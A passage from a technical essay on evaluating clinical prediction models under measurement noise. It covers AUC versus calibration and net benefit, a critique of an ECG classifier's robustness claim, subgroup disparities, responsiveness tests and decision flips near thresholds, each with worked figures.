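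Gabriel and Yusuf's attack did its damage because it moved every pixel in the harmful direction, and there is no reason to expect ordinary errors of the same size to do that. They note that scanner calibration and image compression cause changes of similar size to their smallest attack, but this doesn't support their inference that clinical systems may already be in danger during routine use.

A good result with ordinary errors also does not predict a good result under attack. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, tested four small networks both ways on seven medical image datasets. The network that ranked first under common corruptions, such as blur, noise and compression, kept 92% of its clean performance under them but only 18% under a strong attack. The network that ranked third under corruptions ranked first under that attack, but it kept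 only 30% of its clean performance, which was already weak on most of the datasets.

Robustness to worst-case changes is somewhat better evidence of robustness to random noise than the reverse. If no change of up to 1% per pixel can alter a decision, random changes within that limit can't alter it either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared 229 models on general image datasets and found that training on worst-case examples usually also improved robustness to random noise, while training on random noise did much less against attacks. But a failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful change exists, and robustness within a limit of 1% per pixel gives no assurance about Gaussian noise of 3% or a badly blurred scan.

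Some realistic errors fall between random noise and deliberate attacks. The contrast enhancement that made the model miss so many scaphoid fractures altered each X-ray systematically, in a way that happened to disrupt what the model relied on. Testing with independent pixel noise would not have revealed that weakness, and an attack limited to tiny changes would not have shown that an ordinary image viewer could trigger it.

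## What the performance curve shows and what it hides

A degradation curve plots one performance measure, and the same noise can look mild on one measure and serious on another. In the running example, every measure follows from the same two bell curves, so it is easy to calculate how much they differ.

### One amount of noise, several measures

As before, score noise with standard deviation τ increases the standard deviation of both curves from 1 to √(1 + τ²), which lowers the AUC to Φ(1.281/√(1 + τ²)).

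*Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) gives a general version of this formula for models whose inputs have more error in one setting than another. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* describes the same widening in tests for infection.

At the fixed threshold, sensitivity is Φ(1.644/√(1 + τ²)) and specificity is Φ(0.168/√(1 + τ²)). Sensitivity falls much faster as noise increases. The threshold is far below the average score of patients with the disease, so noise moves many more of their scores from above the threshold to below it than the reverse. The threshold is just above the average score of patients without the disease, so the crossings in the two directions nearly balance.

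Noise also makes the predicted probabilities too extreme. The correct multiplier for the odds of disease is now exp((1.812s − 1.642)/(1 + τ²)) instead of exp(1.812s − 1.642), because a given score is weaker evidence when both curves are wider. The model does not account for the noise, so it still uses the old multiplier. The calibration slope measures this error. It is the factor by which we must multiply the model's log-odds, before adding a constant, to match the actual log-odds of disease. The correct slope is 1, but here it is 1/(1 + τ²), which is 0.8 at τ = 0.5 and 0.5 at τ = 1.

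In *Perioperative risk scores*, an example model with a slope below 1 predicts a risk near 100% for patients whose observed risk is 75%. In the running example, if one patient in ten has the disease and τ = 1, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a true risk of 50%. The error at low predicted risks does more harm. Patients with a predicted risk of 1% have a true risk of 3.2%, which is above the 2.8% at which this clinic acts, but the clinic sends them home because their predicted risk is below that threshold.

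Net benefit puts missed patients and false alarms on one scale. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, write it as

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

where prevalence is the share of patients with the disease and w is the same weight, t/(1 − t), as in the ADNEX calculation. The unit is true positives per patient, so a net benefit of 0.08 is worth as much as finding 8 sick patients in every 100 with no false alarms. Vickers and colleagues compare every model with the simple policies of treating everyone and treating no one. When the follow-up test is cheap and the disease dangerous, the policy to beat is testing everyone.

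With a prevalence of 10% and a threshold of 2.8%, w is 0.0292. Testing everyone has a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.0292, or 0.0737. Without noise, the model has a net benefit of 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.433 × 0.9 × 0.0292, or 0.0836. Its gain over testing everyone is worth about 10 true positives per 1,000 patients.

| | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.900 | 0.874 | 0.818 |
| Missed patients (of 100 with the disease) | 5 | 7 | 12 |
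| False alarms (of 900 without it) | 390 | 396 | 407 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Net benefit | 0.0836 | 0.0814 | 0.0759 |
| Gain over testing everyone | 0.0099 | 0.0076 | 0.0021 |
| Share of the original gain left | 100% | 77% | 21% |

At τ = 1 the AUC's lead over chance has shrunk by a fifth, but the model's advantage over testing everyone has shrunk by about four fifths. Nearly all of that loss comes from seven extra missed patients. At the clinic's threshold, each missed patient counts as much as 34 unnecessary tests, so together the seven count as much as about 250, while false alarms rise by only 17. By τ = 1.17 the clinic would do better to test everyone, although the AUC is still 0.80. Van Calster and colleagues make the general point that no AUC is high enough to label a model useful.

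The size of the loss also depends on the threshold. At τ = 1, a clinic that used the same model but acted only at a risk of 10% or more would keep three quarters of its gain. The AUC curve is the same for both clinics.

A clinic can recover part of the loss if the noise is steady and the clinic knows how large it is. Lowering the threshold to −0.57, where a noisy score again corresponds to a risk of 2.8%, raises the gain at τ = 1 from 0.0021 to 0.0044. A clinic that had seen only the AUC curve would have no reason to lower the threshold.

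Luijken and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a model with a single input. When the input was noisier at validation than during development, the average AUC fell from 0.745 to 0.655 and the median calibration slope was 0.38. When the input was more precise at validation, the AUC rose from 0.655 to 0.745, but the slope was 3.1, meaning the predictions were far too moderate. Calibration stayed intact when the noise was the same at development and validation. Because a change in the noise spoils calibration, a developer who trains a model on artificially noisy data should also check its calibration on clean data.

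In those simulations, random noise did not change the average predicted risk because half of the simulated patients had the outcome, so upward and downward errors cancelled. They don't cancel when the disease is rarer. In the running example, 10% of patients have the disease, but the average predicted risk at τ = 1 is about 14%.

### A published claim of graceful degradation

*DeepArrhythmia* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a noise test that its model "degrades gracefully rather than collapsing". The model reads ten seconds of an electrocardiogram and labels each heartbeat as normal, supraventricular (an extra beat that starts in or near the upper chambers), ventricular (one that starts in the lower chambers) or fusion (a blend of a normal and a ventricular beat). The test used 5,374 beats from 400 segments of the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, chosen so that abnormal beats were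 well represented.

The investigators added either Gaussian noise or baseline wander at four signal-to-noise ratios. They reported two versions of the F1 score, which penalises both missed beats and false labels. Overall F1 pools all beats and equals accuracy, because every beat receives exactly one label. Class-average F1 weights the four classes equally, however rare they are.

| Noise level | Gaussian: overall F1 | Gaussian: class-average F1 | Wander: overall F1 | Wander: class-average F1 |
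|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.848 | 0.561 |
| 24 dB | 0.846 | 0.553 | 0.848 | 0.563 |
| 18 dB | 0.849 | 0.564 | 0.847 | 0.557 |
| 12 dB | 0.841 | 0.541 | 0.844 | 0.548 |
| 6 dB | 0.820 | 0.487 | 0.843 | 0.541 |

At 6 dB of Gaussian noise, overall F1 fell by 2.8 points, and the model misclassified about 150 more beats. F1 for normal beats fell only from 0.916 to 0.899, but F1 for ventricular beats fell from 0.848 to 0.755. For every 100 ventricular beats it labelled correctly, the model made 36 errors (missed beats and false labels together) on the clean signal and 65 at 6 dB.

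The two rare classes did worse still. Their mean F1 dropped from about 0.24 to 0.15, as inferred from the class average and the figures for normal and ventricular beats. Li and colleagues do say that the loss is concentrated in the abnormal classes, but "degrades gracefully" describes the overall figure much better than the results for the beats a cardiologist is looking for.

The gap would be wider on ordinary recordings. In the full test set, about 44,000 of 50,000 beats are normal and about 3,200 are ventricular. A model that suddenly labelled every ventricular beat as normal would lose only about 6 points of overall F1.

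F1 also doesn't separate missed ventricular beats from false ones. A missed run of them can hide a dangerous rhythm, whereas a false one takes up some of a cardiologist's time. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures, and only F1 failed both of their criteria. A model with the wrong probabilities can score higher on F1 than the correct model, and F1 neither describes purely statistical performance nor properly weighs the consequences of different errors.

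Li and colleagues took care to do something many noise tests neglect: they passed the noisy signal through the whole system, redrawing the image of the trace and recalculating the measurements of each beat's shape. But they kept the positions of the heartbeats, and the intervals between them, at their clean values. This separated the effect of a poor signal from the effect of misplaced beats, which they studied in another experiment on the same segments. That is a sound way to find out why a model fails, but it also preserved the timing evidence the model relies on to recognise normal beats. Li and colleagues attribute the stability of the normal class to this intact timing.

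In the separate experiment, the investigators corrupted the beat positions. Shifting a beat by 6 to 30 samples (roughly 17 to 83 milliseconds) lowered F1 for the shifted supraventricular beats by 0.26. Inserting a false beat lowered F1 for the genuine supraventricular beats by 0.30. The model labelled 52% of the false beats as ventricular, so an error by the beat finder can lead the model to report an arrhythmia that the patient doesn't have.

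These results show how much each misplaced beat hurts performance. Predicting performance on noisy recordings also requires knowing how many beats the system's own beat finder misplaces at each noise level, which the paper doesn't report. The number may be small at 6 dB, judging by the beat finders that Mohd Apandi and colleagues tested. But DeepArrhythmia uses a different beat finder, and a complete run using beat positions found in the noisy recordings would have settled the question.

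The choice of noise also favoured the model, whose preprocessing filters out baseline wander. The nearly flat curve for that noise therefore mostly confirms that the filter works. The test left out muscle activity and electrode motion, which are harder to filter out.

The Gaussian curve also ends just as it begins to steepen. The first three steps together lowered class-average F1 by 2.0 points, and the last step alone lowered it by 5.4. The paper describes 6 dB as severe, but PhysioNet's standard noisy recordings go down to −6 dB. The results give no basis for predicting performance there, so the paper's statement that performance "never collapses" can apply only to the range it tested.

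The data support a narrower claim. When the heartbeat positions are known, Gaussian noise down to 12 dB and baseline wander down to 6 dB lower accuracy by less than one percentage point. At 6 dB of Gaussian noise, the model becomes substantially worse at identifying abnormal beats. The paper also describes routing uncertain segments to further analysis as failing safe, but these curves can't show whether that fallback works.

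### Curves for groups of patients

Averaging over patients can hide as much as averaging over classes, because a curve for the whole test set doesn't show whether noise causes a small loss for everyone or a large loss for a few. Suppose that τ is 0.3 in nine patients out of ten and 1.5 in the tenth, perhaps because a tremor keeps moving the electrodes. The classifier in the running example then misses 5.8% of the patients with the disease in the larger group and 18% in the smaller one, or 7.0% overall. If τ is 0.5 in every patient, the overall miss rate is almost the same, at 7.1%.

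*Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (Islam, Li and Glocker, 2023) plotted separate performance curves for patients of different race, sex and age. The study altered the brightness, contrast, sharpness, blur and gamma (which mostly affects mid-grey tones) of chest X-rays and skin images. These changes are systematic rather than random, but the test otherwise has the same form as a noise test, with a fixed model and increasing severity.

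The AUC stayed steady in most cases, but at a fixed threshold the true-positive and false-positive rates changed, often together, and by different amounts for different findings and groups. Islam and colleagues report that the curves showed a disparity for Black patients, who made up 7% of their main X-ray dataset. Networks trained on images with altered brightness, contrast and gamma were generally more robust, but this training worsened results for women in some types of network.

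When both rates rise or fall together and the AUC stays the same, the alteration has probably shifted the group's scores without changing their order. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found that such shifts between groups are common even without added noise. They tested 117 chest X-ray models in each of two hospitals and found no statistically significant difference in AUC between race groups within either hospital. But at the shared threshold, the false-positive rate differed significantly in 107 models in one hospital, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models in the other, by a median of 6.

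If one group's scores in the running example are all 0.5 lower than everyone else's, the classifier misses 13% of that group's sick patients without noise and 21% at τ = 1, compared with 5% and 12% for other patients. The two groups have the same AUC at every noise level, so only curves of sensitivity at the threshold in use would reveal the difference.

Training for robustness doesn't reliably close such gaps. In *FairSAM* (2025), which mostly concerns photographs of faces, two training methods kept accuracy high on corrupted images, but some demographic groups still lost more accuracy than others. The paper's own method penalises that difference, and it also kept the gap between men and women low on chest X-rays.

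The groups that matter most may not be those defined by race, sex or age. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used an algorithm to search for groups in which a model for detecting an enlarged heart performed unusually. The model's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, a wider spread than across the recorded categories, though this is partly because the condition was more common in some groups than in others. In one group the model called almost every X-ray positive, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. For a noise test, sensible groupings include body size, device type, ward, and anything else that affects recording quality.

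Sickness can make measurements noisier, since breathless or confused patients find it hard to keep still. Luijken and colleagues simulated this by doubling the error variance only in patients with the outcome. The AUC fell from 0.706 to 0.655, and the calibration slope fell to 0.55. When they halved the variance in those patients instead, the AUC rose to 0.730. A test that adds the same noise to everyone would miss both effects.

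A separate curve for each group requires many patients. A study would need about 4,600 patients with the disease for a group that makes up 7% of patients to include the 320 from the earlier calculation. With smaller numbers, some groups will appear to do worse by chance, so Lotfinia and colleagues resampled whole patients and corrected for the number of models tested.

### When a flat curve is bad news

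A model that does not use its inputs passes every noise test. This failure would be obvious in a classifier that gave all patients the same score. The more likely danger is a model that performs well on average but does not use one of its inputs, as happened with the ECG measurements in the intensive-care model described earlier.

A simple control is to shuffle one input, giving each patient the value of another patient chosen at random. If performance hardly changes, a flat noise curve for that input shows only that the model doesn't use it. That may be acceptable if the other inputs carry the same information, but it is alarming if the input should sometimes change the decision on its own.

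*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in models that predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data. The researchers started with real patients who had healthy readings and survived, then moved one or more vital signs into ranges that doctors consider critical. A model that reacts properly should raise the predicted risk. The table shows the share of these altered cases in which three models predicted death. An LSTM is a neural network designed for sequences, and the channel-wise version processes each vital sign separately before combining them.

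| Model | One critical vital sign | Several critical vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% |

Overall, the models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in the artificial cases. The investigators also created 12 cases in which vital signs worsened over the 48 hours. Two doctors confirmed that all 12 deserved a high-risk rating, but the three models recognised only 44% of them on average. Giving deaths more weight in training, or adding artificial examples of them, did not solve the problem. A transformer, a newer kind of network, responded better but still overlooked very slow breathing and very high temperature.

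The percentages should be read with some caution. Pias and colleagues labelled a patient as a death whenever vital signs stayed in a critical range, and for all but 18 of 177,507 cases they inferred the label from published ranges instead of asking a doctor. Many real patients with one badly abnormal reading survive, so a predicted risk below the alarm threshold isn't always an error. It is also unusual for a patient's oxygen level to be dangerously low while everything else stays healthy for two days, and the models had seen few such patients in training.

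The direction of the response is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on those labels. When six vital signs were all critically high, logistic regression gave every patient a lower risk than the healthy patient on whom the case was based. The channel-wise LSTM barely changed its prediction across the range of glucose or oxygen readings. Its degradation curve would therefore be almost flat if noise were added to those two inputs, but the same insensitivity makes the model overlook a patient who is short of oxygen.

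### Pairing noise with real change

Pias and colleagues distinguish responsiveness, the ability to react to substantial changes in a patient, from robustness to small disturbances. They warn that pursuing robustness alone can make a model less responsive. One common way to make models robust is to limit the Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. A lower limit reduces the effect of noise but also restricts the response to illness.

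The earlier score that combines age, creatinine and blood pressure shows the conflict. Blood pressure contributes most of the score's ordinary noise, but a real rise of 60 mmHg adds 1.8 to the score, about the difference between the average scores of patients with and without the disease. Removing blood pressure from the model cuts total score noise from 0.28 to 0.09, which makes the model look three times as robust, but the 60 mmHg rise then has no effect on the score.

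Averaging two blood pressure readings avoids this trade-off, because it reduces the score noise and leaves the response to a real rise at 1.8. A noise test alone would favour the model without blood pressure. A paired test, which measures how the same frozen model responds to noise and to real change, would also show that leaving out blood pressure makes the model less responsive to a real rise.

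Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, ran such a test on two treatment policies, which recommend doses of fluid and of drugs to raise blood pressure. The method transfers directly to classifiers. Ren and Liao added noise to creatinine, which should hardly change the recommended dose. They then raised lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, for which treatment guidelines call for more support.

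One system, MedDT, had a relative robustness score of 96.5% under creatinine noise, against 100% for its rival. As lactate rose, however, MedDT's recommended treatment fell to about 15% below the starting level before partly recovering, while its rival's rose steadily by about 10%. Ren and Liao attribute MedDT's behaviour to records of dying patients, whose lactate was high when doctors withdrew treatment and moved them to comfort care. MedDT had also imitated doctors' past decisions more accurately than its rival, so it scored better on the usual measure of performance even though its recommendations moved in the wrong direction.

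The robustness score makes MedDT look somewhat more robust than it is. Its recommendations moved 2.8 times as much as the competing model's under the same noise, but the formula compresses that difference. The choice of creatinine is also debatable, because failing kidneys are a common complication of sepsis and a large real change in creatinine might justify a different dose. Where possible, an investigator should therefore test the same input with both an error of ordinary size and a change large enough to matter to a doctor.

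A clinician should set the direction and minimum size of the expected response before the test. The test should also change related inputs together. Ren and Liao lowered blood pressure alone, then lowered it while raising heart rate and lactate, as happens in shock. The rival system increased the drug dose more steeply in the combined case, while MedDT's response barely differed between the two. On data from a later period, MedDT recommended less of the drug for the patients in shock than for those with low blood pressure alone.

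## What noise does to patients near the decision threshold

Noise changes a patient's care only if it moves their score across the decision threshold, so that the clinic sends home someone it would have recalled or recalls someone it would have sent home. These flipped decisions can be common even when the degradation curve is almost flat, because flips in opposite directions cancel in the averages.

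### One patient's chance of a flip

The margin, m, is the distance between a patient's score and the threshold. Suppose noise adds a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation τ to the score. The decision flips if the error moves the score towards the threshold by more than m, which happens with probability Φ(−m/τ).

At τ = 0.2, that probability is 31% for a margin of 0.1, 16% for a margin of 0.2 and 2.3% for a margin of 0.4. A patient exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance of either decision. Only the ratio of margin to noise matters, so halving the noise has the same effect as doubling the margin.

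τ can vary along the scale, so an investigator needs its value for patients who could plausibly cross the threshold. Robinson and Gelb (2019), in *The Importance of Assay Imprecision near the Screen Cutoff for Newborn Screening*, modelled a blood test in which low enzyme activity suggests disease, with a cutoff of 2 units. An assay with a standard deviation of 0.5 above 3 units and 0.1 below that had almost the same error rates as a perfect assay. When they confined the larger standard deviation to activities below 1 unit, the test missed substantially more affected babies. Those babies have low activities, and an activity of 1 unit is only two standard deviations below the cutoff.

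### The share of all patients who flip

To find the share of all patients who flip, multiply the flip probability at each margin by the share of patients at that margin, then add up the results on both sides of the threshold. If τ is small, the density of scores (f, the share of patients per unit of score) is nearly constant over the narrow range where flips occur. The sum is then

share who flip ≈ f × 2τ × ∫₀^∞ Φ(−u) du ≈ 0.8 τ f

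because the integral equals 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The quantity 0.8τ is also the average size of the error, ignoring its direction. The same reasoning explained why far more MELD scores changed risk category than moved by a full point.

In the running example, the density at the threshold is 0.39 for people without the disease and 0.10 for patients with it. At τ = 0.2, noise changes the decision for about 6.2% of the first group and 1.7% of the second. The table shows where these changes occur among 1,000 people without the disease.

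| Distance from the threshold | People | Changed decisions | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.1 | 79 | 32 | 40% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 78 | 18 | 23% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 150 | 11 | 7% |
| More than 0.4 | 693 | 1 | 0.2% |

Noise flips 6% of classifications overall, but almost no patient has a risk near 6%. The risk is negligible for most patients and close to 50% for about one in 13.

### Why the averages hardly move

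Of those 62 changed decisions, about 32 go from negative to positive and 30 go from positive to negative. The change in specificity depends only on the difference between these two counts, so specificity falls only from 56.7% to 56.5%. The AUC falls from 0.900 to 0.896. A reader who saw only the specificity and AUC would conclude that the noise had almost no effect.

The two flows nearly match because people who become positive start just below the threshold and people who become negative start just above it. The number of people per unit of score (the density) changes little over a distance of about τ, so the two groups are almost the same size. If the density slopes at the threshold, it differs between the groups by an amount proportional to τ. The number of flips is also proportional to τ, so the imbalance between the two directions is proportional to τ². More exactly, the imbalance is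 ½τ² times the slope of the density.

| Per 1,000 people | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the disease: changed decisions | 31 | 62 | 120 |
| Without the disease: extra false alarms | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| With the disease: changed decisions | 8 | 17 | 36 |
| With the disease: extra missed patients | 0.8 | 3.4 | 13 |

Doubling the noise roughly doubles the number of flipped decisions but quadruples the net loss in sensitivity and specificity. As noise decreases, the loss therefore becomes undetectable long before flipped decisions become rare. At τ = 0.1, 3% of people without the disease get a different decision, while specificity falls by 0.03 percentage points.

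Laboratories see the same pattern when they compare two ways of measuring the same substance. In *A Risk Assessment of the Jaffe vs Enzymatic Method for Creatinine Measurement*, Schmidt, Straseski and colleagues (2015) measured creatinine in 529 outpatients by two chemical methods and used each result to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The average difference in creatinine between the methods was zero. But for 29 patients (5.5%), the two estimates fell on opposite sides of one of the four limits that separate the stages of kidney disease, with no statistically significant tendency in either direction. Among the 92 patients within 7.5 units of the most important limit, a filtration rate of 60, the share was 18.5%. The team estimated that ordinary fluctuation in the patients would move about 29% of them across a limit.

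Retraining a model can also change individual decisions while its average performance stays about the same. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 ovarian cancer models, varying the training sample, the modelling method, the definitions of the inputs and the hospital that supplied the data. The mean AUC was 0.92 to 0.93. But on average, 12% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether a given patient's risk reached 10%. Increasing the training sample from 400 to 10,000 patients reduced that figure only to 11%.

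Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained several kinds of model 100 times each. With 500 simulated patients in each training set, a logistic regression and a two-layer neural network were both about 73% accurate. For patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of predictions spanned 26 percentage points with the regression and 49 with the network. In real data on deaths after a heart attack, predictions varied widely among high-risk patients, but many of those patients were so far above the 7% threshold that their decisions did not change. A hospital that uses one frozen model does not face this variation from day to day, so input noise is its more immediate source of flipped decisions.

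### When flips do not cancel

A constant bias changes decisions in one direction only. Noise with τ = 0.2 moves scores up or down by 0.16 on average, so a constant bias of 0.16 changes about as many decisions. With an upward bias, every changed decision among people without the disease is a new false alarm, and specificity falls from 57% to 50%. With a downward bias, every changed decision among patients with the disease is a new miss, as with the miscalibrated analyser described earlier.

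In *Impact of analytical and biological variations on classification of diabetes*, Chai, Ma and colleagues (2017) took blood results from 3,326 people in a Singapore health survey, treated each recorded value as the truth, and simulated repeat tests. With a precise, unbiased method for measuring HbA1c, which reflects long-term blood glucose, 6.8% of people with normal values moved into the prediabetes range. This rose to 19.3% if the laboratory read 2.5% too high and fell to 0.9% if it read 3% too low. Among people with values in the prediabetes range, 23.4% moved into the normal range without bias, compared with 6.9% with the high readings and 56.7% with the low ones.

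Skewed errors, such as ones that are often slightly positive and occasionally very negative, can still cancel if they average zero and stay within the range where the density is nearly flat. Many real faults meet neither condition. Drip fluid in a blood sample, for example, can only dilute it. Suppose such a fault affects 2% of samples and lowers their scores by 1. The classifier then misses about four more of every 1,000 patients with the disease. Random noise with τ = 0.2 in every sample would add slightly fewer misses.

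Cancellation is also weaker where the distribution is steep. In the running example, the distribution for patients with the disease is steep at the threshold, τ = 0.2, and ten of 1,000 such patients go from detected to missed while seven go from missed to detected. Chai and colleagues found a larger imbalance for fasting glucose, because many more people were just below the limit for "impaired" than just above it. For every 100 people in the impaired group, about 47 with normal values moved in and 27 moved out to normal. After exchanges with the diabetes group, the impaired group was about 17% larger.

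A real second survey would probably not show this growth. Its results would contain as much noise as the first survey's, so the two distributions would have the same shape, and equal numbers of patients would cross the threshold in each direction. Repeat testing can therefore show how often decisions flip, but it cannot by itself show how much the noise has already reduced accuracy.

### Two photographs of the same patient

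Repeat images provide the most direct evidence about flips in medical AI. In *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* (2022), Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues describe a woman with a precancerous lesion whose cervix was photographed twice on the same day. On a scale from 0 (normal) to 1 (precancer), a neural network scored one photograph 0.01 and the other 0.98, so either score alone would have looked like a confident answer.

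The study covered four tasks: grading arthritis in knee X-rays, finding precancer in photographs of the cervix, rating breast density in mammograms, and grading retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. For each task, the investigators trained four types of network, with and without dropout. The table shows the results for the two-class networks. Disagreement is the share of patients whose images from the same visit received different classes.

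| Task | What served as the repeat | Disagreement, ordinary network | Disagreement, Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee arthritis | Mirror image of the same X-ray | 5% | 2% |
| Cervical precancer | Second photograph in the same session | 23% | 13% |
| Breast density | Other standard views of the breasts | 22% | 19% |
| Retinopathy of prematurity | Other views of the retina | 31% | 25% |

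Only the cervical images test the effect of taking the same picture again. The public knee dataset had one image per knee at each visit, so Lemay and colleagues simulated the retest by flipping the X-ray horizontally. The networks had seen such flips during training, and flipping adds no new error from positioning or exposure. The knee result is therefore little evidence of what would happen with a real second X-ray.

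The breast and eye images have the opposite problem, because different views can contain different information. In *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease*, Kian Ara, Kubíček and colleagues (2026) asked two ophthalmologists to grade single retinal images. Eighteen of the images came from infants whose full set of images had shown plus disease, a sign of severe retinopathy. One ophthalmologist rated 14 of these 18 images as healthy, and the other rated 17 as healthy. Some disagreement between views therefore comes from differences in what the camera captured. Patients in the breast study also had about five mammograms each, which gives more chances for at least one to disagree.

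Lemay and colleagues found the largest differences between repeat scores near the boundaries between classes. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because they plotted each difference against the patient's mean score. On a scale from 0 to 1, two scores that average 0.05 can differ by at most 0.1, whereas two that average 0.5 can differ by anything from 0 to 1. But arithmetic does not explain why few patients near the boundaries had differences close to zero. Lemay and colleagues attribute this partly to training, which rewards a network for certainty and discourages intermediate scores. A slight change in the photograph can then move an ambiguous case's score from one extreme to the other.

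Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally disable it when they use the finished network. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same image through the network many times with different parts switched off each time, and averages the scores. Lemay and colleagues switched off 10% or 20% of the channels at each dropout layer and used 50 passes, but found little or no further gain after about 20. Networks trained with dropout were also more repeatable than ordinary ones with only a single pass.

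The scores don't appear to have become more stable simply because averaging pulled them all towards the middle, which would have shrunk the margins as well as the noise. The range of scores stayed similar, and the disagreement rate, which depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls, also improved. Across the tasks, disagreement fell by an average of 7 percentage points for all network types except regression, which predicts severity as a number. Regression networks improved less consistently, and for retinopathy their disagreement rose from 16% to 47%. Lemay and colleagues trained each network only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

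More agreement does not always mean more correct answers. When the network assigns different classes to two photographs of one woman, exactly one class is wrong. If the cervical accuracy figures (73% for the ordinary network and 75% with Monte Carlo dropout) apply to the same pairs of photographs, the results break down roughly as follows.

| Women | Ordinary network | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
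| Both photographs right | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| One right, one wrong | 23% | 13% |
| Both wrong | 15.5% | 18.5% |

On these figures, disagreement fell by ten points. About seven of those points became consistent right answers and three became consistent wrong ones. This split is approximate because the margins of error are several points wide.

A later cervical model that used Monte Carlo dropout shows more clearly that scores can stay repeatable while classification gets worse. Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, tested it on images from a smartphone that was not in its training data. The limits that enclosed 95% of the differences between repeat scores widened only from 0.24 to 0.36, which they describe as strong repeatability. But the AUC for separating normal images from the rest fell from 0.88 to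 0.65, and the model did not label any image as normal.

### What to report about flips

A noise test should report the flip rate by margin, as in the table for the running example, and the number of patients in each band. In a test-retest study, the average of a patient's repeat scores estimates the margin better than the first score alone, which contains the error being studied.

It should also report the direction of the flips separately for patients with and without the disease. The following table does this for the running example at τ = 0.2, using 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have the disease.

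| | Negative to positive | Positive to negative |
|---|---|---|
| Without the disease | 285 new false alarms | 273 false alarms avoided |
| With the disease | 7 newly detected | 10 newly missed |

Noise adds a net 12 false alarms and three missed patients. The clinic considers one missed patient as bad as about 34 unnecessary tests, so the three missed patients matter far more than the 12 false alarms.

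A report should also describe in words the consequences that the exchange rate summarises, as Schmidt and colleagues did for kidney function. A patient wrongly placed below the limit of 60 may face further tests, a referral and anxiety, although doctors should confirm the result over three months before diagnosing chronic kidney disease on this basis alone. A patient wrongly placed above it may drop out of follow-up while the disease progresses and miss treatment to lower blood pressure. Doctors are less likely to discover the second error, because a reassuring result seldom prompts a repeat test.

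Agreement between repeat measurements shows whether the simulated noise was realistic. If the errors in two measurements are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × τ, so dividing the observed standard deviation by √2 estimates τ. Two noisy results also disagree more often than a noisy result and a noise-free one, which is the comparison made in the noise test. At τ = 0.2, two noisy results disagree for about 87 of 1,000 people without the disease, compared with 62 in the noise test.

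Published flip rates use different definitions, so the report should state its own. Barreñada and colleagues measure the share of results that differ from the majority, while Miller and Blume measure how often two runs disagree. If a patient's decision is positive in 16% of runs and negative in the rest, the first measure gives 16% and the second about 27%.

Retesting only the patients who were positive the first time makes it look as if the original test flagged too many people. In the running example, about half of the 87 disagreements are positive results that become negative, and the rest are negative results that become positive. A study that retests only the positives would find the first group and miss the second.

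This effect, known as regression to the mean, complicates several studies of repeat testing. In *Discordance in glycemic categories and regression to normality at baseline*, a report from a diabetes prevention trial, 36.1% of participants with impaired fasting glucose had a normal result a median of 40 days later, before any treatment. *Within‐Visit Blood Pressure Variability and Protocol‐Dependent Hypertension Screening Classification* found that when the first reading was high, the average of the next two was below the threshold for more than one in five people. In both studies, the people who changed category tended to start close to the threshold, and both papers acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain some of the change.

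### Are borderline patients a toss-up anyway?

A clinician might reply that decisions that flip because of noise hardly matter near the threshold, because either decision is reasonable for a borderline patient. There is a sound argument for this. *The threshold model revisited* defines the treatment threshold as the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) applies the same logic to prediction models, reasoning that someone who treats every patient above a threshold and none below it must be indifferent between treating and not treating at the threshold.

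The expected loss from a wrong decision grows with the distance between the patient's risk and the threshold. Small noise mostly changes decisions for patients close to the threshold, so the loss from each change is small. In the running example at τ = 0.2, 575 of 10,000 patients get a different decision, but the total loss in net benefit is equivalent to missing fewer than four patients with the disease. The number of changed decisions and the average loss from each are both proportional to τ, so the total loss is proportional to τ².

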